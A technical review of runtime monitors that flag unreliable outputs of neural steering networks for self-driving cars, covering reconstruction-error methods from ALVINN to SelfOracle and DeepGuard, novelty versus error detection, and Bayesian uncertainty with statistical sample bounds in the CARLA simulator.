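In 1992 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used a similar idea to create a numerical measure, the reconstruction error. If a steering network's internal features hold enough information to rebuild the camera image, the image probably resembles the training data. If the rebuilt image is poor, the steering output is less trustworthy. Engineers can use reconstruction error without any examples of failure, but it only measures how familiar an image is, and a network can steer badly on a familiar road or well on an unfamiliar one.

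### ALVINN's second set of outputs

Pomerleau's road follower, ALVINN, was a fully connected network with no convolutional layers. It took an image 30 pixels high and 32 wide, passed the 960 values through a small number of hidden units and gave its steering direction on 30 output units. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau added 960 more outputs, one for each input pixel, and trained the network to reproduce the image there while it learned to steer. This made it an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from an internal code. It trained on several hundred images, recorded in about three minutes while a person drove a quarter to half a mile.

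The reliability score is the correlation between the input image I and the rebuilt image R:

ρ(I, R) = (mean(I·R) − mean(I) · mean(R)) / (σ_I · σ_R)

Here I·R is the two images multiplied pixel by pixel, and σ is the standard deviation of an image's pixel values. A perfect copy gives ρ = 1, and Pomerleau defined the reconstruction error as 1 − ρ.

Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 1, 1, 5, 1, with a bright lane line in third place, and the network rebuilds it as 2, 2, 4, 2. The mean of the products is 6.5, the two images have means of 2 and 2.5, and the product of their standard deviations is 1.5, so ρ = (6.5 − 5) / 1.5 = 1. The error is 0 because the copy has the same pattern as the original, though with less contrast. If the road has a second line, the row becomes 5, 1, 5, 1, but a network trained only on roads with one line might still produce 2, 2, 4, 2. Then ρ = (8.5 − 7.5)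 / 1.73 = 0.58, and the error is 0.42. Pomerleau chose correlation because the brightness and contrast of the two images can differ even when the road is familiar.

He tested the score on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street, which was not in the network's training data. Steering error was the difference between the curvature the network output and the one a person chose. Along the route, steering error and reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92. Both were low on ordinary one-lane images and high at a fork and on the two-lane street.

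A single change of road can produce most of such a correlation. If both errors jump by one unit halfway along a route and vary independently within each half, with a standard deviation of 0.15, their correlation over the whole route is about 0.92, even though neither error helps predict the other within either half. The fork is some evidence that the score reflected more than the change of road, but one short drive is too little to establish how well the score would pick out individual bad frames.

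Pomerleau's system nevertheless used the score in several ways. The vehicle drove faster when the reconstruction was good. When its rough map showed an intersection ahead, the vehicle used a sharp rise in the error to detect that it had reached the intersection and so locate itself on the map. Pomerleau also trained separate networks for one-lane and two-lane roads, ran such networks side by side and let the one with the lowest error steer. The university's Navlab test vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads in this way, at up to 30 mph.

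An engineer could train each network separately and add it to the others without further training. Poor reconstruction scores from every network also indicated that none of them suited the road, which methods that only rank the networks could not detect.

### Why it worked, and whether larger networks keep the advantage

Pomerleau credited the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. With so little capacity, the hidden units encode only features that are common in the training images, such as the position of the road edges. This encoding does not represent an extra lane, so the network reconstructs it incorrectly. He pointed to a theorem about linear networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. It states that an autoencoder with N linear hidden units learns the first N principal components of its training data, the directions along which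 the data vary most. ALVINN's units were not linear, so he treated the theorem only as a guide. *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving* (Pomerleau, 1994) again claimed the method only for "a restricted class of multi-layer perceptrons", meaning fully connected networks of this kind.

A network with few hidden units and narrow training can still reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs with little error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) begins with the linear case. Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.3, 0.3), and the network has one hidden unit. It can learn to compute the average of the pair and output it twice. It then reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), a clear error, but it reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, although that pair is far from all the training data. A small hidden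 layer limits the kinds of variation a network can reconstruct, but not how extreme that variation can be.

Current convolutional networks mostly use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Far enough from the training data, ReLU units stop switching on or off, and the network behaves much like the linear one. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, largely avoid this problem, although Bouman and Heskes found that networks using them can still reconstruct unfamiliar points between two clusters of training data. The experiments Pomerleau cited to support his explanation used sigmoid units, so it may fit the networks of his time better than current ones.

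Bouman and Heskes also trained small convolutional autoencoders on handwritten digits, with a code of two numbers per image. For one of these, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found an image that resembled none of the three but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. This happened even though the network met the two conditions in Pomerleau's explanation, a tiny code and narrow training data.

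They had searched for such images by converting points in the code back into pictures, and a car's camera is unlikely to capture one by chance. The problem is hard to rule out by testing, because it also depended on the random starting weights and sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data, then returned after the next.

### How SelfOracle sets an alarm threshold

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried reconstruction error on modern steering networks. Their monitor, SelfOracle, is separate from the steering network and receives only the camera images, so an engineer can attach it to any steering network without changing it. But its score contains no information about how the network steers, whereas ALVINN steered and reconstructed the image from the same hidden units.

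To test SelfOracle, researchers trained three steering networks, including NVIDIA's DAVE-2, on laps of three tracks in Udacity's driving simulator. They then ran 72 simulations of two laps each, some in the original conditions and the rest in rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or that cycle combined with bad weather. The simulator recorded every time the car crashed or left the road.

SelfOracle came in five versions. The simplest was an autoencoder with one hidden layer, another had five fully connected layers, and a third was convolutional. The fourth was variational, so it encoded each image as a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers. The fifth used an LSTM, a network with a memory, to predict each frame from the frames before it. Each version's score was the average squared difference between the real and rebuilt pixels, smoothed over recent frames so that a single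 odd frame would not set off an alarm. Unlike Pomerleau's correlation, this score counts a difference in overall brightness as an error.

To set the alarm threshold, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution to the errors on normal images. This is a curve for positive quantities with a long upper tail, and a sum of squared pixel errors has roughly that shape. Its two parameters, a shape α and a rate β, take the values that make the observed errors most probable. The engineer then picks an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold θ is the value that a normal error exceeds with probability ε:

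θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(x) is the fitted probability of an error no larger than x. For the variational autoencoder on one dataset, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the average normal error was 15/392, or about 0.038. The formula then puts the threshold at about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for 1%. No step requires a recorded failure, which is useful because the conditions that cause failures are usually the ones missing from the data.

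### What SelfOracle caught

Stocco and Calzana cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in a window that ended more than four seconds before a failure, to leave time for a response. These are the combined results for the three steering networks:

| Autoencoder | Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures detected | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
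|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| One hidden layer | 5% | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Five layers | 5% | 56% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| LSTM | 5% | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Variational | 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| One hidden layer | 1% | 60% | 5.3% | 0.2% |

In normal conditions, the two best versions had false-alarm rates close to the 5% target and below the 1% target, so the gamma curve modelled the reconstruction errors of familiar images reasonably well. In altered conditions, they raised false alarms in at least 10% of safe windows with the 5% target and in about 5% with the 1% target. Stocco and Calzana had expected this. Light rain makes the images unfamiliar even when the car copes with it, so many of these alarms were triggered by images that were indeed unfamiliar, but no crash followed.

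The introduction to the SelfOracle paper pairs the 77% detection rate with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. In the results table, however, the version that caught 77% of failures had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, and versions with a rate below 1% caught at most 60%. At the 77% setting, only 28% of the alarms in altered conditions preceded a failure. About 6% of the time windows in those conditions preceded one. Failures are far rarer on an ordinary road, so the share of correct alarms would be lower there.

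The convolutional autoencoder did worst, although its AUROC was 0.86, against 0.91 for the version with one hidden layer. Its reconstruction errors were therefore usually higher for dangerous windows than for safe ones, but almost all of them fell below the threshold. It also raised fewer false alarms in bad weather than in normal conditions, perhaps because fog and darkness remove detail and make an image easier to reconstruct. The test included only one convolutional design, so the result is better evidence that the threshold method can fail than that Pomerleau's explanation fails for convolutional networks.

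SelfOracle could warn up to six seconds before a crash, and its performance fell only slightly as the required lead time grew. Stocco and Calzana found this surprising and advised caution, because they had designed the injected anomalies to grow smoothly. The weather and light changed over 60 seconds, so an image taken six seconds before a crash usually showed nearly the same conditions as the crash itself. But if low sun blinds the camera as the car rounds a bend, the earlier images may contain no sign of trouble.

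Researchers have since used SelfOracle as a baseline for other monitors. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that methods measuring disagreement among several versions of the steering network itself made better predictions than SelfOracle in the same simulator.

### Acting on the alarms

Stocco and Calzana analysed recordings and left the car's response to an alarm for later work. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, added one. Their system uses the same simulator and threshold method, and its response depends on the size of the reconstruction error:

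| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.059 | Keep driving if the rise is brief; warn the driver above 0.055 |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Slow down as well |
| Above 0.069 | Brake to a stop and hand control to the driver |

They set the last boundary at 0.069 because most collisions in their experiments happened above it. The boundaries are therefore fitted to this simulator, and another camera or autoencoder would need new ones.

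With the variational autoencoder, DeepGuard predicted 80%, 83% and 93% of failures for the three steering networks. Across all its autoencoders, its responses prevented 87% to 89% of the failures it predicted. Multiplying the two rates for the variational version shows that it prevented about 71% to 85% of all failures. Hussain and colleagues chose a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the measured rates were 10% to 15%, which they attribute to mild weather that looked unusual without endangering the car. A false alarm is more dangerous in this system than in SelfOracle, because a car that brakes to a stop for no reason can cause a collision behind it.

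Hussain and colleagues conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle, but they took SelfOracle's figures from the earlier experiments. They had trained their own steering networks on about three times as many images and recorded new drives, so these differences may explain some of the improvement. They also criticise SelfOracle for acting only after a failure, referring to a pause after each crash. Stocco and Calzana left this period out of their analysis while the car recovered.

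### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

The false alarms in mild weather illustrate the main objection to this approach, which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. A perfect novelty detector rejects every input from outside the training distribution, which is a different set from the inputs that a particular network gets wrong. A perfect failure monitor rejects that second set, which changes whenever an engineer retrains the network, even on the same data.

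Some unfamiliar scenes are harmless, such as a cleared road with snow beside it. An autoencoder trained on summer images will reconstruct the snowy verges badly, but the lane lines are clearly visible and the network may still steer well.

A scene can look familiar and still be harmful, such as a bend on a road from the training data where the lane line has worn away. Suppose the missing paint covers 100 of the 13,200 pixels in an image 66 pixels high and 200 wide, and the autoencoder restores the usual line, with an error of 0.4 at each of those pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. This adds 0.4² × 100 / 13,200, or about 0.0012, to the average squared error. In SelfOracle's fitted example, normal errors averaged 0.038 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the alarm threshold was 0.056. The increase would be too small to distinguish from normal variation, although the missing line may be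 the one feature the steering depends on.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much the difference matters for image classifiers. They simulated a perfect novelty detector and counted how many of a classifier's errors it caught. They tested two network designs on 27 collections of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed objects of unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. It also rejected many correct answers. At one level of added brightness, the classifier was right on 80% of images, so rejecting them all would discard four correct answers for every error.

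They then compared six real monitors and found that the monitors ranked differently at detecting novelty than at detecting errors. In research on landing aircraft by camera, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the objection that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that a novelty score can miss signs of failure that are common in the training data.

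Novelty detection can be defended on the grounds that caution is right on an unfamiliar road even if the steering is correct, since nobody has tested the network there. This is a fair defence of the alarms for snowy verges, at least while such alarms are rare, but it does not address the worn line. SelfOracle's detection rate is stronger evidence than a novelty test would be, because Stocco and Calzana counted crashes and departures from the road. However, they chose conditions that were both unfamiliar and likely to cause crashes, where novelty and error coincide most.

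Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping the existing methods but judging them by the errors they catch. They also suggest fitting a monitor only to training images that the network gets right, so that the images it gets wrong do not count as examples of safe input. For one simple monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and left the share of alarms that were correct at 68%. For lane following, the equivalent would be to fit SelfOracle's gamma curve only to frames on which the network steers well.

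Another approach is to predict the error itself. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network that estimates how far PilotNet's steering will be off from a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the steering. It predicted failures better from these maps than from the camera images. On a worn bend, such a map might show that the steering depended on the verge. But the second network must be trained on recorded errors, so it loses the main advantage of reconstruction, which needs none. On kinds of road absent from its training data, its estimate is as doubtful as the steering.

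For aircraft, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether an image activates the internal features that the output has been shown to rely on. An image can look normal and produce a confident output without activating those features, which is close to the case of the worn line.

### A network that encodes steering with the scene

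In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (2018), Amini, Schwarting and colleagues returned to Pomerleau's arrangement, in which one network both steers and rebuilds the image. Their convolutional layers resemble PilotNet's and compress each image into 25 variables, each with a mean and a variance. They trained one variable to match the curvature of the human driver's path and used it as the steering output. The other 24 could encode anything that helped the decoder, the network's second half, rebuild the image. Some came to represent lane markings, nearby vehicles and weather, although nobody had labelled these.

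To score an image, the system draws 20 random samples of the 25 variables from their distributions and decodes each into a picture. For every pixel this gives a mean and a standard deviation. The novelty score is the average over all pixels of

|actual value − mean rebuilt value| / standard deviation

If a pixel's actual value is 0.8 and its mean reconstructed value is 0.6, it scores 2 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.5 when it is 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives less weight to pixels on which the 20 pictures disagree, so a large score means the decoder was consistently wrong. Amini and colleagues set the alarm at the 95th percentile of the scores on the training images, so the false-alarm rate on those images is 5% by definition.

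Amini and colleagues collected about four hours of driving around Boston with a Toyota Prius. After training on daytime images, the system flagged as novel 97% of night frames and every frame from a malfunctioning camera sensor. Rebuilding the image made steering less accurate, a risk that Pomerleau had foreseen but not observed in his own tests. The steering loss on held-out images was 4.4, against 3.8 for a similar network that only steered. Amini and colleagues considered the two roughly equal, since the mean error was only 1.4° at the steering wheel.

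There is some evidence that the network is more uncertain when it steers badly. Its average uncertainty was about 18 times as high on the images where it steered worst as on those where it steered best. Most of the bad cases showed the car at a large angle to the road, which was rare in the training data. But the comparison uses only the two extremes, so it doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The uncertainty also rose on sharp bends in general, where the camera captures less of the road ahead.

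Reconstruction is also less closely tied to control than the design suggests. Steering is only one of 25 variables, and the novelty score averages over the whole image. The most uncertain pixels were around other vehicles, on the distant horizon and in the snow beside the road, none of which necessarily affects how the car should follow its lane. Amini and colleagues did not report how well the network steered at night, because they assumed its output was untrustworthy without night training. The 97% therefore measures how often the method detected darkness. The network may still have steered well in some of the flagged frames, for example on a well-lit street with clear lane lines.

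## Bayesian steering networks in the CARLA simulator: confidence with a statistical guarantee

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. An engineer draws many sets of weights from the distribution, runs the same image through each network and treats disagreement among the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. This disagreement concerns the steering itself, whereas reconstruction error measures how familiar an image is. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) describes such networks steering a simulated car, with a statistical guarantee on their confidence figures. The guarantee limits the error from drawing a finite number of samples, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of the distribution or the realism of the simulator.

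### A distribution over weights

Before training, the engineer chooses a prior p(w), a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible. Bayes' rule then combines it with the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The result is the posterior. It gives high probability to weights that reproduce the driver's steering and are also plausible under the prior.

Suppose a toy network steers by w₁·a + w₂·b degrees, where a is the sideways shift of the lane line in the image and b is the amount of snow. Under the prior, each weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The training set has 100 frames without snow, so b is always 0, while a is 1 or −1 and the driver's angle varies randomly by about 1°. Training on these frames reduces the standard deviation of w₁ to 1/√101, or about 0.1, but leaves the standard deviation of w₂ at 1 because w₂ had no effect on any of them. If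 a is 1 on a new frame without snow, the outputs of networks drawn from the posterior have a standard deviation of about 0.1°. If b is also 1, the standard deviation of the outputs rises to about 1°, even though nobody labelled snow as unusual.

The toy model's posterior has an exact formula because the output is a weighted sum. A real steering network has nonlinear layers and many thousands of weights, so engineers have to approximate its posterior.

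### Three approximations

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, originally to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs each image through the network many times. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) uses the mean of the outputs as the steering command and their variance, plus a constant for noise, as the uncertainty.

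Suppose three units each contribute 2° to a steering angle of 6°. Switching off any one and multiplying the other two by 1.5 to compensate still gives 6°. If the contributions are 9°, −3° and 0°, the total is again 6°, but switching off each unit in turn, with the same scaling, gives −4.5°, 13.5° and 9°. The spread of these results therefore shows how much the steering angle depends on individual units, which is an indirect sign of how well the training data determined it.

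Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own bell curve and adjusts the means and widths until the combined distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. It is fast, but it treats the weights as independent (the "mean-field" assumption), which can hide uncertainty. In the toy network, let a and b now be the shifts of the left and right lane lines. They are always equal in training because the lane has a constant width, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. If the lane widens so that a is 1 and b is −1, the output depends only on that difference. The output's standard deviation is 1.4° under the exact posterior but 0.14° under the mean-field approximation.

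Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose low points are the most probable weights. To get a new sample, it gives the ball a random push and follows its path for a number of steps (ten in the CARLA experiments). It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that keeps the samples distributed according to the posterior. With enough samples the result is correct, but collecting them can take very long. In *Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Hoffmann and Klein (2021) applied the method to only the last layer of a steering network, with 355,543 training images, and found that using variational inference instead saved several days of computing.

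### Dropout in convolutional layers

Ordinary dropout switches off individual units, which has little effect in a convolutional layer. Each filter in the layer produces a grid of outputs called a feature map, and neighbouring values in it tend to be similar because they come from overlapping patches of the image. If dropout removes a few of them, the others still carry nearly the same information.

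For example, suppose a filter in the next layer averages a 5 × 5 block of values that all equal 1, and dropout keeps each value independently with probability 0.9 and divides the kept values by 0.9. The random losses largely cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of 0.07. If dropout instead keeps or removes all 25 values together, the standard deviation is 0.33, five times as large.

Spatial dropout removes whole feature maps in this way. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2018) compared it with ordinary dropout in a steering network with five convolutional layers, using more than seven hours of driving in a Toyota Prius. Training converged faster with spatial dropout. The paper also divided each steering error by the predicted variance, so higher scores are worse and a large error with low predicted uncertainty scores highest.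 The average was 1.74 for spatial dropout and 2.67 for ordinary dropout. Predicting larger variances everywhere can also lower the score, but the paper describes the estimates from spatial dropout as tighter, so that probably doesn't explain the difference.

The predicted variance was higher on tight bends, which were also rarer in the data. The group took this as a sign that uncertainty rises where data are scarce. Part of the rise may simply come from dropout, which multiplies the contributions of units by random factors. Larger steering outputs tend to have larger contributions, so the same random factors would change them more.

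### Two measures of confidence

Michelmore and colleagues avoided the problem of dropout in convolutional layers by keeping those layers fixed. They adapted PilotNet to greyscale images of 64 × 48 pixels from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network output a softmax over steering angles, divided into bins of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the car followed the most probable bin. They trained the dropout version first, froze its convolutional layers and first fully connected layer, and applied all three approximations only to the later layers.

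Their measure of *probabilistic safety*, η₁, is the probability that the car stays within a set of safe states, such as the area between two boundary lines, at every moment up to a time T. It describes a whole drive, so they estimated it by running the simulator many times and counting the safe runs.

*Real-time decision confidence*, η₂, is the probability that, for a single image, a network drawn from the posterior gives a steering value within a distance ε of the one the car has chosen. If 700 of 1,000 sampled networks do so, the estimate is 0.7. When half the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, η₂ is about 0.5, which shows an ambiguity that averaging the steering angles would hide.

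They combined η₂ with *mutual information*, which measures how much the sampled networks disagree. It equals the entropy, −Σ p log p, of the networks' averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual networks. If every network gives left and right 50% each, both terms are 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and the mutual information is 0. If half the networks give left 100% and the other half give right 100%, the averaged probabilities are the same, but each network's own entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. The networks in the second case have learned conflicting answers, which suggests a gap in the training data.

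### Why 738 samples

Both measures are probabilities that an engineer estimates by counting successes in n independent samples. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far such a count can stray from the true probability, gives the number of samples needed. For an error of at most θ, except with probability γ,

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives ln 40 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 samples are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% requires only 1,060 samples, but reducing the error to 0.01 at 95% confidence requires 18,445, because the number of samples is inversely proportional to the square of the error.

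The required number of samples does not depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the scene, and because it is known in advance, the samples can run in parallel. It is also conservative, since the usual bell-curve approximation needs at most 385 samples for the same precision. Michelmore and colleagues mention that sequential methods, which stop once the evidence is sufficient, may need fewer.

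For η₂, the car would need 738 samples per image, or 14,760 per second at 20 images per second. Freezing the early layers makes this feasible, because they then give the same result for every sample and run only once per image. In the original PilotNet, the layers after the first fully connected one have 5,510 of the network's 27 million connections. Running them 738 times takes about 4 million multiplications, roughly 15% of those in one pass through the whole network.

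An error of 0.05 is small enough for a warning system but much too large to establish that a car is safe on the road. Even if the car completes all 738 simulated runs without a failure, the tighter bound for that case shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.4%, or one run in 250.

### The obstacle test

Michelmore and colleagues placed the simulated car 40 m from a stationary vehicle on a single road. They first let the car drive without any warning system, to see how its uncertainty changed as it approached the obstacle. Mutual information rose sharply, and they used these runs to choose thresholds for three responses:

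| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake safely and ask the operator to take over |

Mutual information can identify cases that decision confidence misses. If 80% of the sampled networks predict one steering angle with certainty and the other 20% predict a very different one with certainty, the decision confidence is 0.8, which is above both of its thresholds. The mutual information is 0.50, which is high enough that the car slows down.

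In conditions the network had not been trained for, the version with variational inference had a safety probability of 0.00 without the warning system and 0.90 with it, each with a margin of 0.05. The warning system therefore prevented most collisions. In conditions the network had been trained for, the car with the warning system had a safety probability of 1.00, and the system never prompted the operator to take over.

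The test is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a new hazard, because the group chose the thresholds after watching the uncertainty rise in front of this kind of obstacle. SelfOracle's threshold needed no recorded failures. The two conditions were also extremes, since without the monitor the car always crashed in one, and in the other the monitor had nothing to warn about. Many of SelfOracle's false alarms came between these extremes, in bad weather that the car could handle. A stopped car also counts as safe, so in such weather a monitor could get a perfect safety score by stopping the car for no reason.

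### The roundabout test

In a second scenario, Michelmore and colleagues started the car about 10 m from a roundabout. The training data came from CARLA's built-in autopilot, which drove through the roundabout and took the first exit, always in the "clear noon" weather setting. The group then varied the weather and measured how often each version stayed between the safety boundaries, with no warning system to stop it.

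| Approximation | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 |
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, with rain | 0.58 |

Variational inference failed mainly by veering into the roundabout's centre lane. Monte Carlo dropout was the only version with a perfect score in the training weather. It also did slightly better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in dim afternoon light, but it failed badly in rain.

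Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored lower than variational inference, although it is the most faithful approximation in theory. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to its high variance, which sent more of its paths over the boundary. A wide posterior may accurately reflect what the data leave uncertain and still steer a car poorly. The comparison also somewhat favours dropout, because all three versions used early layers trained with the dropout version's later layers. Since the car drove without the monitor, the figures measure how well each version drove, not how useful its uncertainty was.

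The two figures for dropout also show how much an overall safety probability depends on the mix of conditions. Rain must have made up at least about a third of the runs to lower the average from 0.87 to 0.58, even if the car failed on every rainy run. With rain on a tenth of the runs, the same car would have scored at least 0.78.

The group suggests using low scores to decide where to collect more training data. It expects that retraining the dropout version in all weathers would probably bring it back to a perfect score, but did not test this.

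### What the guarantee covers

For η₁, the bound guarantees that the estimate is probably close to the value that unlimited runs of the same simulator, with the same mix of weather, would give. It cannot detect a fault in the simulator. In 2019, NVIDIA's simulated results improved while its real car became less steady, and more simulated miles would only have made the misleading estimate more precise.

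For η₂, the bound applies to whichever approximate posterior the engineer samples from. In the example of the widening lane, let ε be 0.5°. Under the exact posterior, the output has a standard deviation of 1.4°, and 28% of the sampled networks fall within 0.5° of the central value. Under the mean-field approximation, the standard deviation is 0.14°, and more than 99.9% fall within that range. An engineer who draws 738 samples from each would report a confidence of about 0.28 for the exact posterior and 1.00 for the approximation, with the same guaranteed margin of 0.05. The car would brake at once under the exact posterior and continue without a warning under the approximation.

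The networks can also agree and be wrong. If every recorded driver cut a particular corner, even networks drawn from an exact posterior would all cut it.

### When a strange image produces familiar features

Freezing the early layers saves computing time, but it also limits what the Bayesian layers can detect. In the snow example, the toy network was uncertain because snow changed b. In a real network, the convolutional layers have to compute b from the image. If no training image contains snow, training does not reward filters for responding to it, and the frozen layers may give b = 0 on a snowy road too. The output's standard deviation is then 0.1°, the same as on a dry road, however well the engineer approximates the posterior of w₂.

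Researchers call this *feature collapse*. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studied it in networks that end in a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. That distance is measured between features, so the model is confident about any image whose features are close to those of the training images.

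They trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether the models' uncertainty could distinguish these from photographs of house numbers. One model classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly but had an AUROC of 0.498 at recognising the house numbers, which is no better than guessing. Constraining the early layers to keep different images apart raised the AUROC to 0.959, and raised another model's from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. The AUROC of 0.498 still shows that a network can classify familiar images well while its features completely fail to separate them from unfamiliar ones.

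In these models, the training objective encourages collapse. It includes a penalty, the logarithm of a determinant, that falls as the features of the training images become more alike. For two images whose features have a correlation of ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ² if noise is ignored. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.02. Steering networks are usually trained without such a penalty, but their training also encourages collapse, though less strongly. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a network that learns only to predict labels can discard much of its input, including the parts that would reveal a change in conditions.

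More varied final layers can't restore the lost information. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) notes that this limit applies to every score computed from frozen features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that dropout in the last layer alone clearly improves on softmax probabilities but gives only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network.

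The CARLA results do not show how much collapse affected the steering network. Its features must have responded to the obstacle, because mutual information rose as the car approached, but the training recordings included a stationary vehicle on one stretch of road. Rain would be a better test, since all the training weather was clear. Michelmore and colleagues report that the dropout version drove badly in rain, but not whether its confidence fell.

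### Remedies for collapse

One group of remedies constrains the early layers so that the distance between two images' features stays roughly in proportion to the distance between the images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A penalty during training is easy to add but sensitive to its settings. Reversible layers, from which the input can be recovered exactly, give a guarantee but need much more memory. The third method, which the researchers preferred, combines residual connections with spectral normalisation.

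A residual layer outputs its input plus a correction, x + g(x), and spectral normalisation limits how quickly g can change. If g changes by at most 0.9 times the change in x, two inputs that are 1 apart must produce outputs at least 0.1 apart, so different inputs cannot produce the same output. The guarantee weakens with each added layer. After five such layers, the minimum distance is 0.00001, although the actual distance in a trained network may be much larger. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) found no overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images with this kind of constraint, and some overlap without it.

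The 2016 PilotNet has no residual connections and compresses 39,600 input values into 1,152 before its fully connected layers, so it can't preserve every distance between images. Even a network that preserved them all would place a bend with a worn lane line close to familiar images, because the wear changes so few pixels.

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, keep the early layers as they are and estimate how much uncertainty they would have added. They calculate how strongly the output depends on each early weight, approximate these dependences as weighted sums of the last layer's features, and enlarge the last layer's variance accordingly. They prove that the result is never smaller than the ordinary last-layer variance. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and measured AUROC on house numbers and on CIFAR-100,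 which has photographs of other objects:

| Source of uncertainty | House numbers | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Bayesian last layer with correction | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Dropout in the last layer | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Dropout throughout | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| SNGP (distance-preserving layers) | 0.85 | 0.52 |

On house numbers, dropout throughout the network did far better than dropout in the last layer alone, which supports the concern about frozen layers. No method did well on other objects, which look much more like the training photographs. SNGP, which uses the combination that van Amersfoort and colleagues preferred, did worse here than an ordinary Bayesian last layer, so the large gains from preserving distances may depend on the network and how it is trained.

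The correction doesn't solve complete collapse either. The only information its formula uses about a new image is the last layer's features, so two images with identical features still receive identical variances.

### Calibrated on average, unreliable on each frame

Hoffmann and Klein tested Bayesian last layers on comma2k19, a set of more than 33 hours of recordings from California highways. They trained a PilotNet on 43,736 frames, from which they had removed lane changes and erratic driving, and evaluated it on another 10,472. The last hidden layer had ten features, and only the ten weights applied to them were Bayesian.

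Their method aims for *marginal calibration*, meaning that the average of all the predicted distributions matches the distribution of steering angles that drivers used. If drivers steer more than 10° on 2% of frames, the predicted probabilities of doing so should average 2%. They replaced each recorded angle with its position on a standard bell curve, so that an angle larger than 97.7% of the others became 2. The network learned to predict these positions, and the method then converted its predictions back into angles. This makes the average correct on the training frames by construction. On new frames, the average still matched the drivers' distribution more closely than that of any other method they compared.

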